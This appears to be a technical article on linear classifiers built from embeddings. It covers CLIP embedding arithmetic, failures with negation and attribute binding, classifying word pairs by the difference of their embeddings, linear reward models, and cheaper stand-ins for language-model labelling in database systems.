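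Suppose a collection of holiday photos has an average cosine of 0.24 with "a photo of a beach" and 0.21 with "a photo of a city". CLIP multiplies cosines by about 100 before converting them to probabilities, so the 0.03 difference gives a photo with no evidence either way odds of e³, about 20 to 1, in favour of the beach. If the two classes are about equally common, subtracting the average score of some unlabelled photos removes most of this bias, much as centring would. Otherwise, setting the threshold requires a few labelled photos.

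The gap between text and image embeddings also means a direction should come from two text embeddings or two image embeddings, not one of each. Subtracting the text embedding for "cat" from the average embedding of a hundred dog photographs gives a vector that mostly points from text to images, rather than from cats to dogs.

### Adding a text difference to an image

Because the gap cancels when we subtract one text from another, the result can in principle move an image's embedding without taking it out of the image region. Take a photo of a cat on the grass, add dog − cat, and the nearest image should show a dog on the grass. Couairon, Douze and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Arithmetic of Multimodal Queries for Image Retrieval*, tested this with about 6,000 images and 18,000 requests to change the subject, the object or the relation between them. The query was

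x + λ(a − b)

where x is the image, a and b are the new and the old word, and λ sets the strength of the change. A separate model, which reads an image and a caption together, judged whether the retrieved image matched the caption that the edit should produce. The scores are percentages of successful edits, with less weight on the most common ones:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Text difference added to the image (λ = 1) | 15.9 |
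| The same with λ = 3 | 35.4 |
| Image replaced by its nearest caption, then edited | 39.7 |
| Text difference added after fine-tuning CLIP (λ = 1) | 48.2 |
| Search with the target caption itself | 65.9 |

The plain arithmetic works about one time in six. Tripling the difference helps a lot, but editing a caption still works better than editing the image. That comparison is a little unfair because the candidate captions came from the test. The last row shows how well CLIP does when someone types in the right answer, so the search accounts for part of the failure.

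Fine-tuning trained one extra linear layer on top of each network, using ordinary captioned photographs and no examples of edits. It worked best with a softer training objective than the one that gave the best ordinary image search, so a space that is good for searching isn't necessarily good for arithmetic. Couairon and colleagues also swapped in text networks whose embedding differences worked better on captions, but this did not help with images. FastText edited captions correctly 94.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the fine-tuned CLIP text network, but on images FastText scored 47.5 and the CLIP network 48.2.

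Taking differences between whole sentences instead of single words raised the score to 53.5 with λ = 1.5. Couairon and colleagues treat this as a diagnostic, not a usable method, because the sentences were the test's own captions. A frequent error after fine-tuning was an image with the right new object but the wrong relation to it, an example of the problem with relations described below.

### When the background counts as evidence

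An image's embedding is roughly the sum of the embeddings of the things in it. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, made 300,000 scenes by pasting objects onto random backgrounds, then measured the cosine between each scene's embedding and the sum of the embeddings of its two parts. The cosine was about 0.82 for the main versions of CLIP and 0.91 for those of SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind. For similar networks trained on images without captions, it was 0.64 to 0.75.

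These cosines may be inflated because Zaazou and Thomas did not subtract the average image embedding first. If every pair of images had a cosine of 0.7, a scene would score 1.4/√3.4 ≈ 0.76 even against the sum of two images unrelated to it. The ranking of the models could partly reflect the size of the vector their image embeddings share.

Whatever the exact figure, if x is roughly object plus background, then x·(a − b) adds up evidence from both. The Waterbirds test shows water birds and land birds against both water and land backgrounds. CLIP with text prompts had an accuracy of 74.5% overall and 51.3%, about chance, on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. SigLIP 2 scored 72.4% and 50.9%.

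Zaazou and Thomas used the additive structure to fix this. They averaged each object's embedding over many random backgrounds, which leaves the object plus a constant, and then retrained the image network to output that average whatever the background. A linear classifier on the new embeddings was over 90% accurate in the worst group, even when every water bird in the classifier's training images appeared in front of water. But this method requires retraining and labelled bird photographs, so descriptions alone are not enough.

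### Negation

The sum-like structure does more damage on the text side, where Zaazou and Thomas found that the encoders behave much like bags of words. Suppose we want to find street photos without dogs, and use the prompts "a photo with a dog" and "a photo with no dog". If a text embedding were exactly the sum of its words' vectors, the difference between the prompts would be

(photo + with + a + dog) − (photo + with + no + dog) = a − no

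The subtraction cancels the part of the embeddings that represents the dog. We would get the same direction for cats or cars, so it could not sort photographs by whether they contain dogs. Real text networks take some account of context, so a little information about dogs survives, but the embeddings of the two prompts remain very close together. Captions give the networks little chance to learn the difference, because people rarely describe what a picture doesn't show.

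NegBench (Alhamoud et al., 2025) tests how well vision-language models handle negation, using about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. In one task, the model searches for images that match a request that includes a negation. In another, it answers multiple-choice questions by picking the right caption for an image from several that affirm or deny the presence of objects. The models often did no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning CLIP on millions of synthetic captions with negation raised recall on the negated searches by 10% and accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 28%. Training data is therefore part of the cause, but the fine-tuned models still make many errors.

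Text embeddings also have trouble with negation. NevIR (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tests this with pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with one query for each document. A model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right document higher for both queries, so random guessing scores 25%. Most systems that embed the query and the document separately scored about 25% or lower. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) found that language models that read the candidate documents side by side did better, but still worse than people.

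For a single object, the remedy is to keep the negation out of the text. We can embed "a photo of a dog", rank all the images by their cosine with it, and keep those below a threshold. For "a street with no dogs", we can embed the two parts separately and score images by

x·(street − λ·dog)

with λ chosen on a few examples. The subtraction then does the work that the word "no" failed to do. This won't handle sentences in which the scope of the negation matters, such as "not all the dogs are on a lead".

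### Which attribute belongs to which object

"A red cube and a blue sphere" contains the same words as "a blue cube and a red sphere". If a sentence's embedding is the sum of its word embeddings, the two sentences have the same embedding. The difference between them is then zero, so a classifier built from that difference can't separate them at any threshold. The same is true of "the dog chases the man" and "the man chases the dog". Researchers call this the binding problem.

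Winoground, a set of 400 items from 2022, tests whether a model can match two images to two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People got every comparison right on 85.5% of the items. A standard version of CLIP did so on 8%, below the 17% or so expected from random guessing. Some items are also hard for other reasons, such as unusual images or the need for common sense.

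Retraining has partly helped. In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to reject captions whose words they had swapped. On their own test, its accuracy at choosing between two captions rose from about 60% to about 80% for relations and 70% for attributes. Some of that gain may not reflect better understanding of images. The 2023 benchmark paper SugarCrepe showed that swapped captions in tests like this are often so implausible that a model can reject them without using the image.

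The limit may come from the embedding space itself rather than the training data. In *Is CLIP Ideal? No. Can We Fix It? Yes!*, Kang and colleagues (2025) defined conditions for an ideal joint space of images and text. They proved that a space cannot represent basic image content correctly and also handle binding, spatial relations or negation if it gives each image and each text a single vector and compares them by cosine. Their alternative keeps separate vectors for the parts of an image and the words of a text, and feeds the full table of similarities between them to a small network.

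The proof depends on those conditions. With enough dimensions, dot products can reproduce any finite table of scores between images and captions, including one with every binding right. For example, a model could have one direction for "red cube" and another for "blue cube", and the two sentences about cubes and spheres would then have different sums. But ten colours and a hundred objects would need a thousand such directions, before counting sizes, materials or who is chasing whom, and CLIP's shared space often has 512 dimensions. More than 512 directions can fit if they aren't exactly at right angles, but they start to interfere with one another. Training on ordinary captions also does little to teach a model these directions, since it can usually tell the right caption from the others in its batch by the objects alone.

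Cropping the image can sometimes avoid the binding problem. If an object detector finds the cube and crops it, an ordinary two-prompt classifier can compare "red" with "blue" on an image that contains only one object. Cropping loses the relations between objects, so classifying those requires a model that processes the image and text together.

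## Classifying a pair by the difference of its embeddings

The classifiers described so far take a single item, but some questions are about two, such as whether a dog is a kind of animal, whether Paris is the capital of France, or which of two replies is better. A simple approach is to subtract one embedding from the other and give the classifier the difference. This works well for comparing items on a single scale, but it can't reliably match capitals to their countries, and common tests of such relations can miss the problem.

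### Fifteen relations between words

*Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues, 2015) uses 12,458 word pairs from 15 relations. Seven relations concern meaning, such as category and member (animal, dog) or cause (cook, eat), and four are inflections. The other four are nouns made from verbs (approve, approval), the prefix "re-", collective nouns (army, ants) and set phrases such as "give approval". The dataset excludes synonyms because it includes only relations with a fixed direction. For each pair, the team subtracted the first word's vector from the second's in seven sets of static word vectors, including word2vec, GloVe and a factorised PMI table.

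They first clustered the differences without labels. The clusters matched the true relations with a V-measure (where 1 is perfect) of about 0.36 for word2vec, 0.31 for GloVe and 0.21 for two older models. Inflections formed clean clusters, with about 90% of the third-person verb pairs in a single one. Pairs related by meaning scattered across clusters by topic, so subtraction had evidently not removed the topic. Whole-and-part pairs split into weapons, dwellings and vehicles, and collective nouns ended up in a mixed cluster of pairs whose second word was an animal.

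On the nine relations with enough data, a linear classifier trained on labelled pairs reached an average F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.84 for labelling each cluster with its most common relation. A classifier with a curved boundary did slightly worse than the linear one.

In that test, every pair belonged to one of the nine relations. Vylomova and colleagues then trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each relation, with a curved boundary, and tested the classifiers on equal numbers of related and random word pairs. Precision fell sharply for some relations. The classifiers had learned what kinds of word appear on each side of a relation but not which words belong together, so they accepted (turn, took) as a past tense and (series, radio) as a whole and its part.

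To correct this, the team added two kinds of deliberately wrong pairs to the training data. Reversed pairs swap the two words, and shuffled pairs replace the second word with one from another pair in the same relation. The last two columns of the table give precision and recall with random pairs in the test set, before and after this change:

| Relation | Example | F1 on related pairs only | Before | After |
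|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category and member | animal, dog | 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.84 |
| Whole and part | airplane, cockpit | 0.97 | 0.13 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.84 |
| Action and object | zip, coat | 0.98 | 0.44 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.90 |
| Plural | year, years | 0.83 | 0.95 / 0.68 | 1.00 / 0.68 |
| Third person | accept, accepts | 0.98 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Past tense | know, knew | 0.98 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.97 / 0.84 |
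| Third person to past | creates, created | 0.98 | 0.76 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.93 |
| Prefix "re-" | vote, revote | 0.82 | 1.00 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 0.13 |
| Collective noun | army, ants | 0.95 | 0.43 / 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.41 |

For whole-part pairs, F1 rose from 0.24 to 0.89. Recall fell, however, and for collective nouns the drop nearly cancelled the gain in precision. The recall figures are only relative, because the team hand-checked only random pairs that at least one classifier had accepted.

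### Why true pairs let false pairs through

A linear classifier on the difference scores each word separately:

w·(a − b) = w·a − w·b

Write s(a, b) for this score. Adding up the scores of two true pairs gives

s(Paris, France) + s(Berlin, Germany)
= w·Paris − w·France + w·Berlin − w·Germany
= s(Paris, Germany) + s(Berlin, France)

If both true pairs score above a threshold t, their scores add up to more than 2t, and so do the scores of the false pairs. At least one false pair must therefore also score above t, because two scores of t or less can't add up to more than 2t.

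Suppose Paris scores 5, Berlin 4, France 2 and Germany 1. The true pairs, Paris with France and Berlin with Germany, then each have a difference of 3, but the false pair of Paris with Germany has a difference of 4. Any threshold that accepts both true pairs also accepts that false one. Different weights or more training data can change which false pair is accepted, but at least one always will be.

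The problem gets worse with more pairs, because the argument applies to every two true pairs. With n capitals and their countries, a classifier that accepts all n true pairs must also accept at least n(n − 1)/2 false ones. For 100 countries that is 4,950 false pairs, so precision over all possible combinations is at most 2%. A test may show none of these errors if its false pairs are random words, because few of those would pair a capital with the wrong country.

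A linear classifier can't learn which words belong together from shuffled training pairs. Shuffling doesn't change the average offset, so the difference of means between true and shuffled pairs is about zero. Reversing the pairs flips the sign of the average offset, so reversed pairs do help the classifier learn which word should come first.

Vylomova and colleagues could benefit from shuffled pairs because their classifiers had curved boundaries. If both capitals have exactly the same offset m from their countries, then

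Paris − Germany = m + (France − Germany)

Berlin − France = m − (France − Germany)

The false pairs lie on opposite sides of m, so a boundary that encloses m can exclude both, while a flat boundary can't. This works only if offsets vary less from pair to pair than the countries differ from one another. It is uncertain how well it worked here, because the test set contained random pairs but no shuffled ones.

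### Memorised category words

In 2015, Omer Levy and colleagues found that supervised classifiers of this kind often learn which words are typical category names rather than the relation between the two words. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) gives the example of a training set with (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), all marked as correct. The classifier may learn to accept any pair that ends in "animal", including (rose, animal). A linear classifier can easily make this mistake because a category word with a high enough score of its own puts the pair over the threshold with almost any partner.

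*Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations* (2016) reports that a 2014 comparison of embedding differences, products, sums and concatenations had already found that supervised methods generally beat unsupervised ones, partly because they reused what they had learned about individual words.

A classifier can also recognise category names that were not in its training data. Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, examined the weights of a classifier trained on both words' vectors. The classifier mostly detected traces of phrases such as "animals such as cats" and "animals including cats". Writers use many category names in such phrases, so the classifier can recognise new ones by the same traces, but a high score for "animal" doesn't show that a rose is an animal.

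Levy and colleagues proposed testing on words that don't appear in the training pairs. When Vylomova and colleagues did this, the precision of their original classifiers fell quickly as they added random pairs, up to five times the number of related pairs. Training with reversed and shuffled pairs largely prevented the drop, though recall was much lower. At the highest number of random pairs, the classifiers trained this way had a higher F1 than the original ones.

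*Improving Hypernymy Detection* argues that such a split is stricter than most applications require. In use, a classifier will often be given a new pair in which one or both words appeared in its training data. The split also shrinks the dataset by discarding every pair that has one word in the training vocabulary and the other in the test vocabulary. A test closer to ordinary use would pair category words from the training data with words that don't belong to those categories.

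### Features that compare the two items

Concatenation puts the two embeddings end to end, so each gets its own weights. The score is u·a + v·b, and the difference is the special case v = −u. Separate weights help when the two words have different characteristics, such as a verb and a noun. But the score is still a sum of one term per word, so the proof about swapped pairs still applies.

Products and absolute differences avoid the problem. Take a single coordinate that is 1 for Paris and France and −1 for Berlin and Germany:

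| Pair | Difference | Product | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, France | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Berlin, Germany | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris, Germany | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Berlin, France | −2 | −1 | 2 |

No threshold on the difference separates the true pairs from the false ones, but a threshold on either of the other features does.

Swapping the two words leaves both features unchanged, so they can't distinguish (Paris, France) from (France, Paris). A classifier that used only these features would also accept (Paris, Paris). A classifier for capitals must therefore combine them with the difference or the concatenation, which it can use to check that the first word is a capital and the second a country. LRCos, an analogy method, likewise combines a classifier with similarity. Roller and Erk also added word similarity to their classifier, along with a measure of whether the category word occurs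 in the same contexts as its members. *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* (2018) adds products.

Coordinate-by-coordinate products only help if the same coordinates represent France in both words. A more general score, a·Mb, uses a matrix M to weight every product of a coordinate of a with a coordinate of b. With 300-dimensional vectors, M has 90,000 weights to fit. Alternatively, one can embed a sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and classify that embedding. The embedding model can then compare the words before classification, although the embedding may still not preserve which word plays which role.

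### Which experience is more pleasant?

Giving each item its own score is the right approach when the question is which of two items ranks higher on one scale. A hundred scores determine all 4,950 comparisons between a hundred items, and those comparisons are always consistent, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. With a threshold of zero, swapping the two items reverses the answer.

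*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) defined a test of this kind as part of a benchmark called ETHICS. A model must score each short scenario so that the more pleasant one in a pair gets the higher score. For example, "I bought a new toothbrush. The bristles felt soft" should score higher than a version in which the bristles hurt the speaker's gums. The set has about 23,000 pairs, which crowdworkers wrote and ranked from the point of view of a typical person in the United States.

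In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether ready-made embeddings contain a scale of pleasantness. They standardised the embeddings, used principal component analysis to find their directions of greatest variation, and fitted a logistic regression to each pair's differences along those directions. With a single component, the labels only determine which end of the scale is more pleasant and where to put the threshold.

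One component of OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings ordered 73.9% of the test pairs correctly, where guessing gets 50%. BERT-large, an older language model, scored 74.6% after fine-tuning on the whole training set. The best result in the study was 81.8%, with 300 components. Often, 10 to 50 components were enough to get close to the best accuracy. Freire and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 reached 88% on ETHICS with prompting alone.

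The study covered four families of models. With 300 components, larger models never did worse than smaller ones in the same family, on average over the prompts, but larger DeBERTa models sometimes did worse with one component. Prompt wording also mattered more with fewer components, so results from a single component are less dependable.

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), an earlier account of the project, drew a stronger conclusion in favour of differences. Its best single-component accuracy was 73.7% when the components came from differences between scenarios and 68.4% when they came from individual scenarios. The 2024 paper reached its 73.9% with individual scenarios and found only a small average advantage for differences, which it reports with low confidence. Subtracting before or after the projection gives the same result, so the choice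 between differences and individual scenarios affects only which directions the analysis finds. Differences should favour pleasantness, because content the two scenarios share, such as toothbrushes, cancels out.

These results show that the embeddings contain a usable scale, but the choice of data helped the unsupervised method find it. The scenarios were chosen to differ in pleasantness, which makes pleasantness more likely to be a leading direction. In a general collection of texts, the first component would probably represent something else.

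### Linear reward models

Developers use the same kind of comparison to train chatbots. People choose the better of two replies, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard approach, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a − w·b))

This is logistic regression on the difference, without a constant term. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the score often comes from a small linear layer on a language model's final activation. That activation depends on both the prompt and the reply, so it can encode how well they fit together before the subtraction. Developers usually train the whole network, but they can also freeze the language model and fit only w.

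Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, fitted such a layer to 550,000 comparisons. They also computed the principal components of the differences between preferred and rejected replies, treated the first 100 as separate scorers, and weighted them using a few labelled comparisons of the kind they wanted to predict. RewardBench tests chat, safety and reasoning, while RPR tests more personal preferences, such as humour and scientific rigour. The table gives accuracy, with the same weighting applied to random directions for comparison:

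| Test and frozen model | One trained layer | 100 random directions | 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B reward model | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| RewardBench, Llama 3 8B reward model | 87.1% | 85.7% | 88.5% |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2 9B chatbot | 75.9% | 77.0% | 83.0% |
| RPR, Gemma 2B reward model | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| RPR, Llama 3 8B reward model | 84.4% | 82.3% | 93.1% |
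| RPR, Gemma 2 9B chatbot | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

The random directions are a fairer baseline than the single layer, which had no access to the extra labelled comparisons (15 per category for RewardBench and 5 for RPR). The components beat the random directions in every row. A single direction has to average over people who want different things, and on user-friendliness the single layer on Gemma 2B was right only 50.6% of the time.

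The paper's theoretical argument for using principal components is less convincing. Let z be a preferred embedding minus a rejected one, E an average over pairs, and λ the strength of the penalty on large weights. For small scores, the best w satisfies

½E[z] − ¼E[zzᵀ]w − 2λw = 0

Luo and colleagues centre the differences, which makes E[z] zero, and conclude that w can be a principal component. That conclusion would require the second term to be positive, but it is negative, so the only solution is w = 0. Centring removes the average difference between preferred and rejected replies, which is the signal the model needs. The first principal component still scored within a percentage point of the trained layer on RewardBench, perhaps because both models tested had already been trained as reward models and their activations varied most with quality.

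Learning one person's preferences is harder because there are so few choices to learn from. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked each participant to make 20 choices between films or between actions in moral dilemmas. With 4,096-dimensional embeddings, many weight vectors fit the same 20 choices. A student who picks Brown over Penn State could be choosing it for its small classes or its position in the alphabet, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

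Their solution was to have a language model list reasons for choosing each option, group the reasons into ten themes such as privacy or emotional depth, and score the options on each theme. They then fitted one direction per theme and used only those ten directions to learn a person's preferences. Compared with ten random directions, this raised accuracy on held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. The theme directions were also more accurate than ten principal components on dilemmas and about as accurate on films, although they captured only about half as much of the variance.

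Participants in other groups could correct what the model had inferred about them. Simply confirming or removing inferences raised accuracy by another 4.5 points on dilemmas but didn't help on films. People still preferred the corrected summaries of their taste in films, so their approval did not reliably indicate accuracy.

Frozen embeddings also make reward models much faster to train. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained small nonlinear models on 10,000 examples in 8 to 28 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter language model took 79 minutes on a graphics processor. The small models matched the fine-tuned one on harmlessness, and did as well or better when labels were few or noisy. They fell behind on helpfulness, where the fine-tuned model gained more from additional and cleaner labels. An existing reward model supplied the labels,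 so the experiment doesn't directly measure agreement with human judgments.

A reward model can judge most pairs correctly and still choose badly from a larger set. If it ranks 100 replies perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, it gets 98% of the pairs right but picks the worst reply. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that a linear layer on frozen image-and-text representations made a strong reward model, but that higher accuracy on preference pairs did not always mean better selection of the best answer from several. Retraining on checked outputs from the captioning model improved the choice of captions but lowered benchmark accuracy.

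## Filtering large collections and replacing language-model calls

A language model can supply the labels used to train a linear classifier. Suppose a shop wants to find the positive reviews among ten million. Labeling each one with a language model would take ten million calls. The shop could instead have the language model label a random thousand, fit a logistic regression to the embeddings of those reviews, and use it to classify each remaining review with one dot product. The classifier learns to reproduce the language model's labels, including its mistakes, so it can agree with the language model almost perfectly and still misclassify reviews.

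### Google's database system

Chung, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *100x Cost & Latency Reduction*, built prototypes of this method for two Google products. BigQuery analyses very large tables, and AlloyDB serves applications that need fast answers. A user writes a database query with a condition in plain English, such as "The review is positive", and BigQuery then takes these steps:

1. It draws a random sample of rows, 1,000 in some of the tests.
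2. A language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) labels the sample.
3. It fits a logistic regression to the embeddings of the sample, giving more weight to the rarer class.
4. It compares the classifier's predictions with the language model's labels.
5. If the classifier is within 10 percentage points of the language model, it sorts the rest of the table. Otherwise the language model does.

The weights compensate for unequal class sizes. If 100 of the 1,000 sampled rows are positive, each positive counts nine times as much as each negative. When the sample contains very few rows of one class, the system can also create synthetic examples of that class.

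A failed attempt wastes little, because the language model has to label the sampled rows anyway. But BigQuery runs the check in step 4 on the same rows that trained the classifier, and a regression with 768 weights can fit 1,000 labels much better than it predicts new ones. The fallback may fail to start when the classifier has overfitted, which is when it is most needed. Holding back 200 of the labels for the check would fix this without requiring more labels. If the classifier agreed with 90% of them, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4 points either way, which is precise enough for a 10-point rule.

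In AlloyDB, Chung and colleagues train the classifiers in advance for queries that recur often. This leaves time to test them on separate data, but someone has to retrain them as the table changes.

### Where the savings come from

Chung and colleagues compared the method with sending every row to the language model, using tables of Amazon reviews. The table shows how many times cheaper and faster it was:

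| Rows | Cost, stored embeddings | Latency, stored embeddings | Cost, new embeddings | Latency, new embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9× | 1.6× | 2× | 1.3× |
| 100,000 | 81× | 6× | 2.5× | 3× |
| 1,000,000 | 422× | 30× | 2.5× | 5× |
| 10,000,000 | 728× | 320× | 2.5× | 5× |

A short formula explains the cost columns. Let N be the number of rows, n the number the language model labels, and r the cost of everything else per row, as a fraction of one language-model call. Then

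saving = N / (n + rN)

With stored embeddings, n ≈ 1,100 and r ≈ 0.00126 reproduce all four figures almost exactly. In a small table, the labels account for most of the cost, so ten times as many rows bring nearly ten times the saving. In a very large table, the labels add little to the cost and the saving approaches 1/r, or about 790, very close to the 792-fold saving that Chung and colleagues report for a classifier trained in advance.

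If the system has to compute the embeddings for each query, r rises to about 0.4 and the saving can't exceed a factor of 2.5, however large the table is. The larger savings therefore apply when the embeddings already exist or will be reused for many queries on the same collection.

Latency improves because BigQuery spreads larger tables over more machines, which reduces the time per row. Classifiers trained in advance were a constant 111 times faster than the language model in the AlloyDB test, and 991 times faster in a separate comparison on ten million rows.

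### Accuracy by task

The F1 scores below compare each method's answers with the datasets' own labels, and average over the classes where there are several:

| Task | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews (400,000 rows) | 0.965 | 0.959 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.940 | 0.950 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 0.880 | 0.890 |
| Topic of BBC news | 0.830 | 0.823 |
| Toxic comments | 0.653 | 0.648 |
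| Purpose of a banking query (77 classes) | 0.700 | 0.707 |
| Whether a text supports a claim | 0.782 | 0.853 |
| Emotion (6 classes) | 0.428 | 0.475 |
| Whether coordinates are near the ocean | 0.344 | 0.354 |
| Whether a patient describes anxiety | 0.214 | 0.230 |

On sentiment, topic and toxicity, the classifier scores within about a point of the language model. It scores 7 points lower on fact checking, where the answer depends on how two texts relate rather than on what either is about, and 5 points lower on emotion, where the six classes overlap heavily in the embedding space.

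The last two rows show the more worrying failures. On the ocean question, the classifier reaches 97% of the language model's F1, but both are nearly useless. A check that only compares the two could easily pass the classifier, so finding out whether the answers are right requires labeling some examples by hand.

The classifier can also outperform the language model that labeled its training data. On a smaller set of Amazon reviews, the classifier scored 0.860 and the language model scored 0.739. Chung and colleagues suggest that a simple linear rule smooths out the language model's errors. This should work when the errors are scattered, because a linear boundary can't fit them, but consistent errors shift the boundary.

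Their test on Californian housing data fits this explanation. In one part of the table, the language model's F1 was only 0.334. A classifier trained on labels from the whole table scored 0.617 there, while one trained only on that part scored 0.296. Better labels from the rest of the table apparently made up for the poor ones in that part.

The language model's prompt affects both scores. When Chung and colleagues asked it to choose among the five BBC topics, instead of answering yes or no for each, its precision and recall were both 0.94 and the classifier's were both 0.95. With more classes, the classifier needs more labels. On the 14 categories of DBpedia, an encyclopedia dataset, the classifier's recall was 0.65 with 1,000 labels, 0.95 with 4,000 and 0.96 with 8,000, compared with 0.98 for the language model.

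Chung and colleagues give a detailed comparison of classifiers for only one dataset, a collection of tweets, and more complicated classifiers did not help there. Logistic regression had an F1 of 0.867. A support vector machine scored 0.861 and took 50 times as long to train, and two methods based on decision trees scored 0.841 and 0.858. The choice of embedding model mattered more. Google's small open model, Gemma, was the cheapest of three but consistently gave the worst classifiers.

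### Ranking search results

BigQuery can also rank documents by how well they answer a query. It first picks the 500 documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's as candidates. The language model labels a random 200 of them, and a classifier trained on those labels ranks the candidates. Chung and colleagues scored the results with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten. They also tested a re-ranker, a model trained to read a query and a document together and judge how well they match.

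| Dataset | Relevant documents per query | Classifier | Language model | Re-ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 493.5 | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.738 |
| TREC-DL-2022 | 189.3 | 0.446 | 0.537 | 0.419 |
| HellaSwag | 1.0 | 0.134 | 0.247 | 0.617 |
| SciFact | 1.1 | 0.010 | 0.508 | 0.746 |

SciFact provides almost no positive examples to learn from. If only one of the 500 candidates is relevant, a random sample of 200 will miss it 60% of the time, leaving the classifier with no positive examples, and will otherwise contain just one. HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible ending to a short scenario, has the same shortage and also requires common-sense reasoning.

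The re-ranker was best on five of the six datasets that Chung and colleagues tested, at 2.5% of the classifier's cost. It needs no labels for a new query and can process 100 documents per call. On the sixth dataset, TREC-DL-2022, which grades relevance on four levels using a detailed rubric, the language model was best. The classifier outperformed the re-ranker there, at 40% of the language model's cost. Training a new classifier for every search therefore makes sense only when many documents are relevant and the criteria are unusual.

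### Falling back one item at a time

Google's fallback applies to a whole query. Many other systems, called cascades, decide item by item. They set two thresholds, accept the classifier's answer for items that score above the upper one or below the lower one, and send the rest to the language model. If the classifier handles a share s of the items and agrees with the language model on a fraction q of those, the overall agreement is

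1 − s(1 − q)

With s = 0.8 and q = 0.95, the cascade makes a fifth as many calls on unlabelled items and agrees with the language model 96% of the time.

The thresholds come from another labelled sample, and setting them reliably is harder than one would expect from the formula. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, tested four cascades on ten collections of documents, from biomedical sentences to film scripts. One of them, ScaleDoc, trains a small neural network on embeddings. It was meant to agree with a large language model at least 95% of the time, but it did so reliably (in at least 95 of 100 runs) on only four of the ten collections. On contracts and film scripts, even documents with high scores were often negatives. The contracts average 8,000 words and the scripts 23,000, and the questions concern details that a single embedding may not preserve,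 such as whether the protagonist acts on false information.

ScaleDoc reduced the cost of language-model tokens on all ten collections but was faster on only three. In this test it used 10% of the documents for training and another 10% for setting thresholds, so it could reduce the number of calls at most fivefold. Preparing the documents took up much of the time saved by making fewer calls. Small language models generally ranked the documents better than ScaleDoc's network, but they have to read every document for every question.

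ScaleDoc's network isn't linear, so its results are better evidence about embeddings and thresholds than about linear rules. A simpler classifier might do worse on hard questions or better when labels are scarce. *Towards Online Adaptive LLM-based Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes this trade-off, in which simple models may separate the classes poorly and complex ones may overfit a few hundred labels.

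Another approach avoids training a classifier. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups the embeddings into clusters and has the language model label a sample from each. If nearly all the sampled items in a cluster have the same label, the system gives that label to the rest. It splits mixed clusters again and sends the items in any that stay mixed to the language model. Clustering can handle a class that consists of several separate clumps, which a single hyperplane often can't. The system made between 1.28 and 355 times fewer calls than earlier systems, with similar accuracy. The wide range suggests that the reduction depends heavily on whether items in the same cluster tend to have the same label. For all six questions that Hou and colleagues examined, items close together in the embedding space were more likely to have the same label,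 but for some questions the likelihood fell only gradually with distance.

### Embeddings against language models

A broader comparison comes from El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*. They tested 26 embedding models and ten language models on 37 tasks. The best scores in each group were:

| Tasks | Best embedding model | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (8 tasks) | 90.8 | 85.2 |
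| Retrieval (6 tasks) | 56.0 | 64.5 |
| All 37 tasks | 77.2 | 77.6 |

The overall difference is well within statistical noise. One pass through the tests cost $0.11 with the best embedding model, Octen-8B, and $154 with the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A cheaper language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, cost about $3 and scored 81.9 on classification. Much of the language models' cost comes from the reasoning they write before they answer, and reducing that reasoning changed classification scores by less than a point in the models tested.

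The classification result is weaker evidence for linear classifiers than it looks. El Assadi and colleagues classified embeddings by nearest neighbours, which gives a text the label of the most similar labelled texts and can draw a boundary of any shape. This method used the full labelled training set for each task, while the language models were given only instructions and the class names. Adding five worked examples did not help the one language model they tested this way, but five is very few for a task with 77 classes. Some embedding models had also been trained on similar data. A classifier trained on a language model's labels, as in Google's system, lacks the advantage of better labels.

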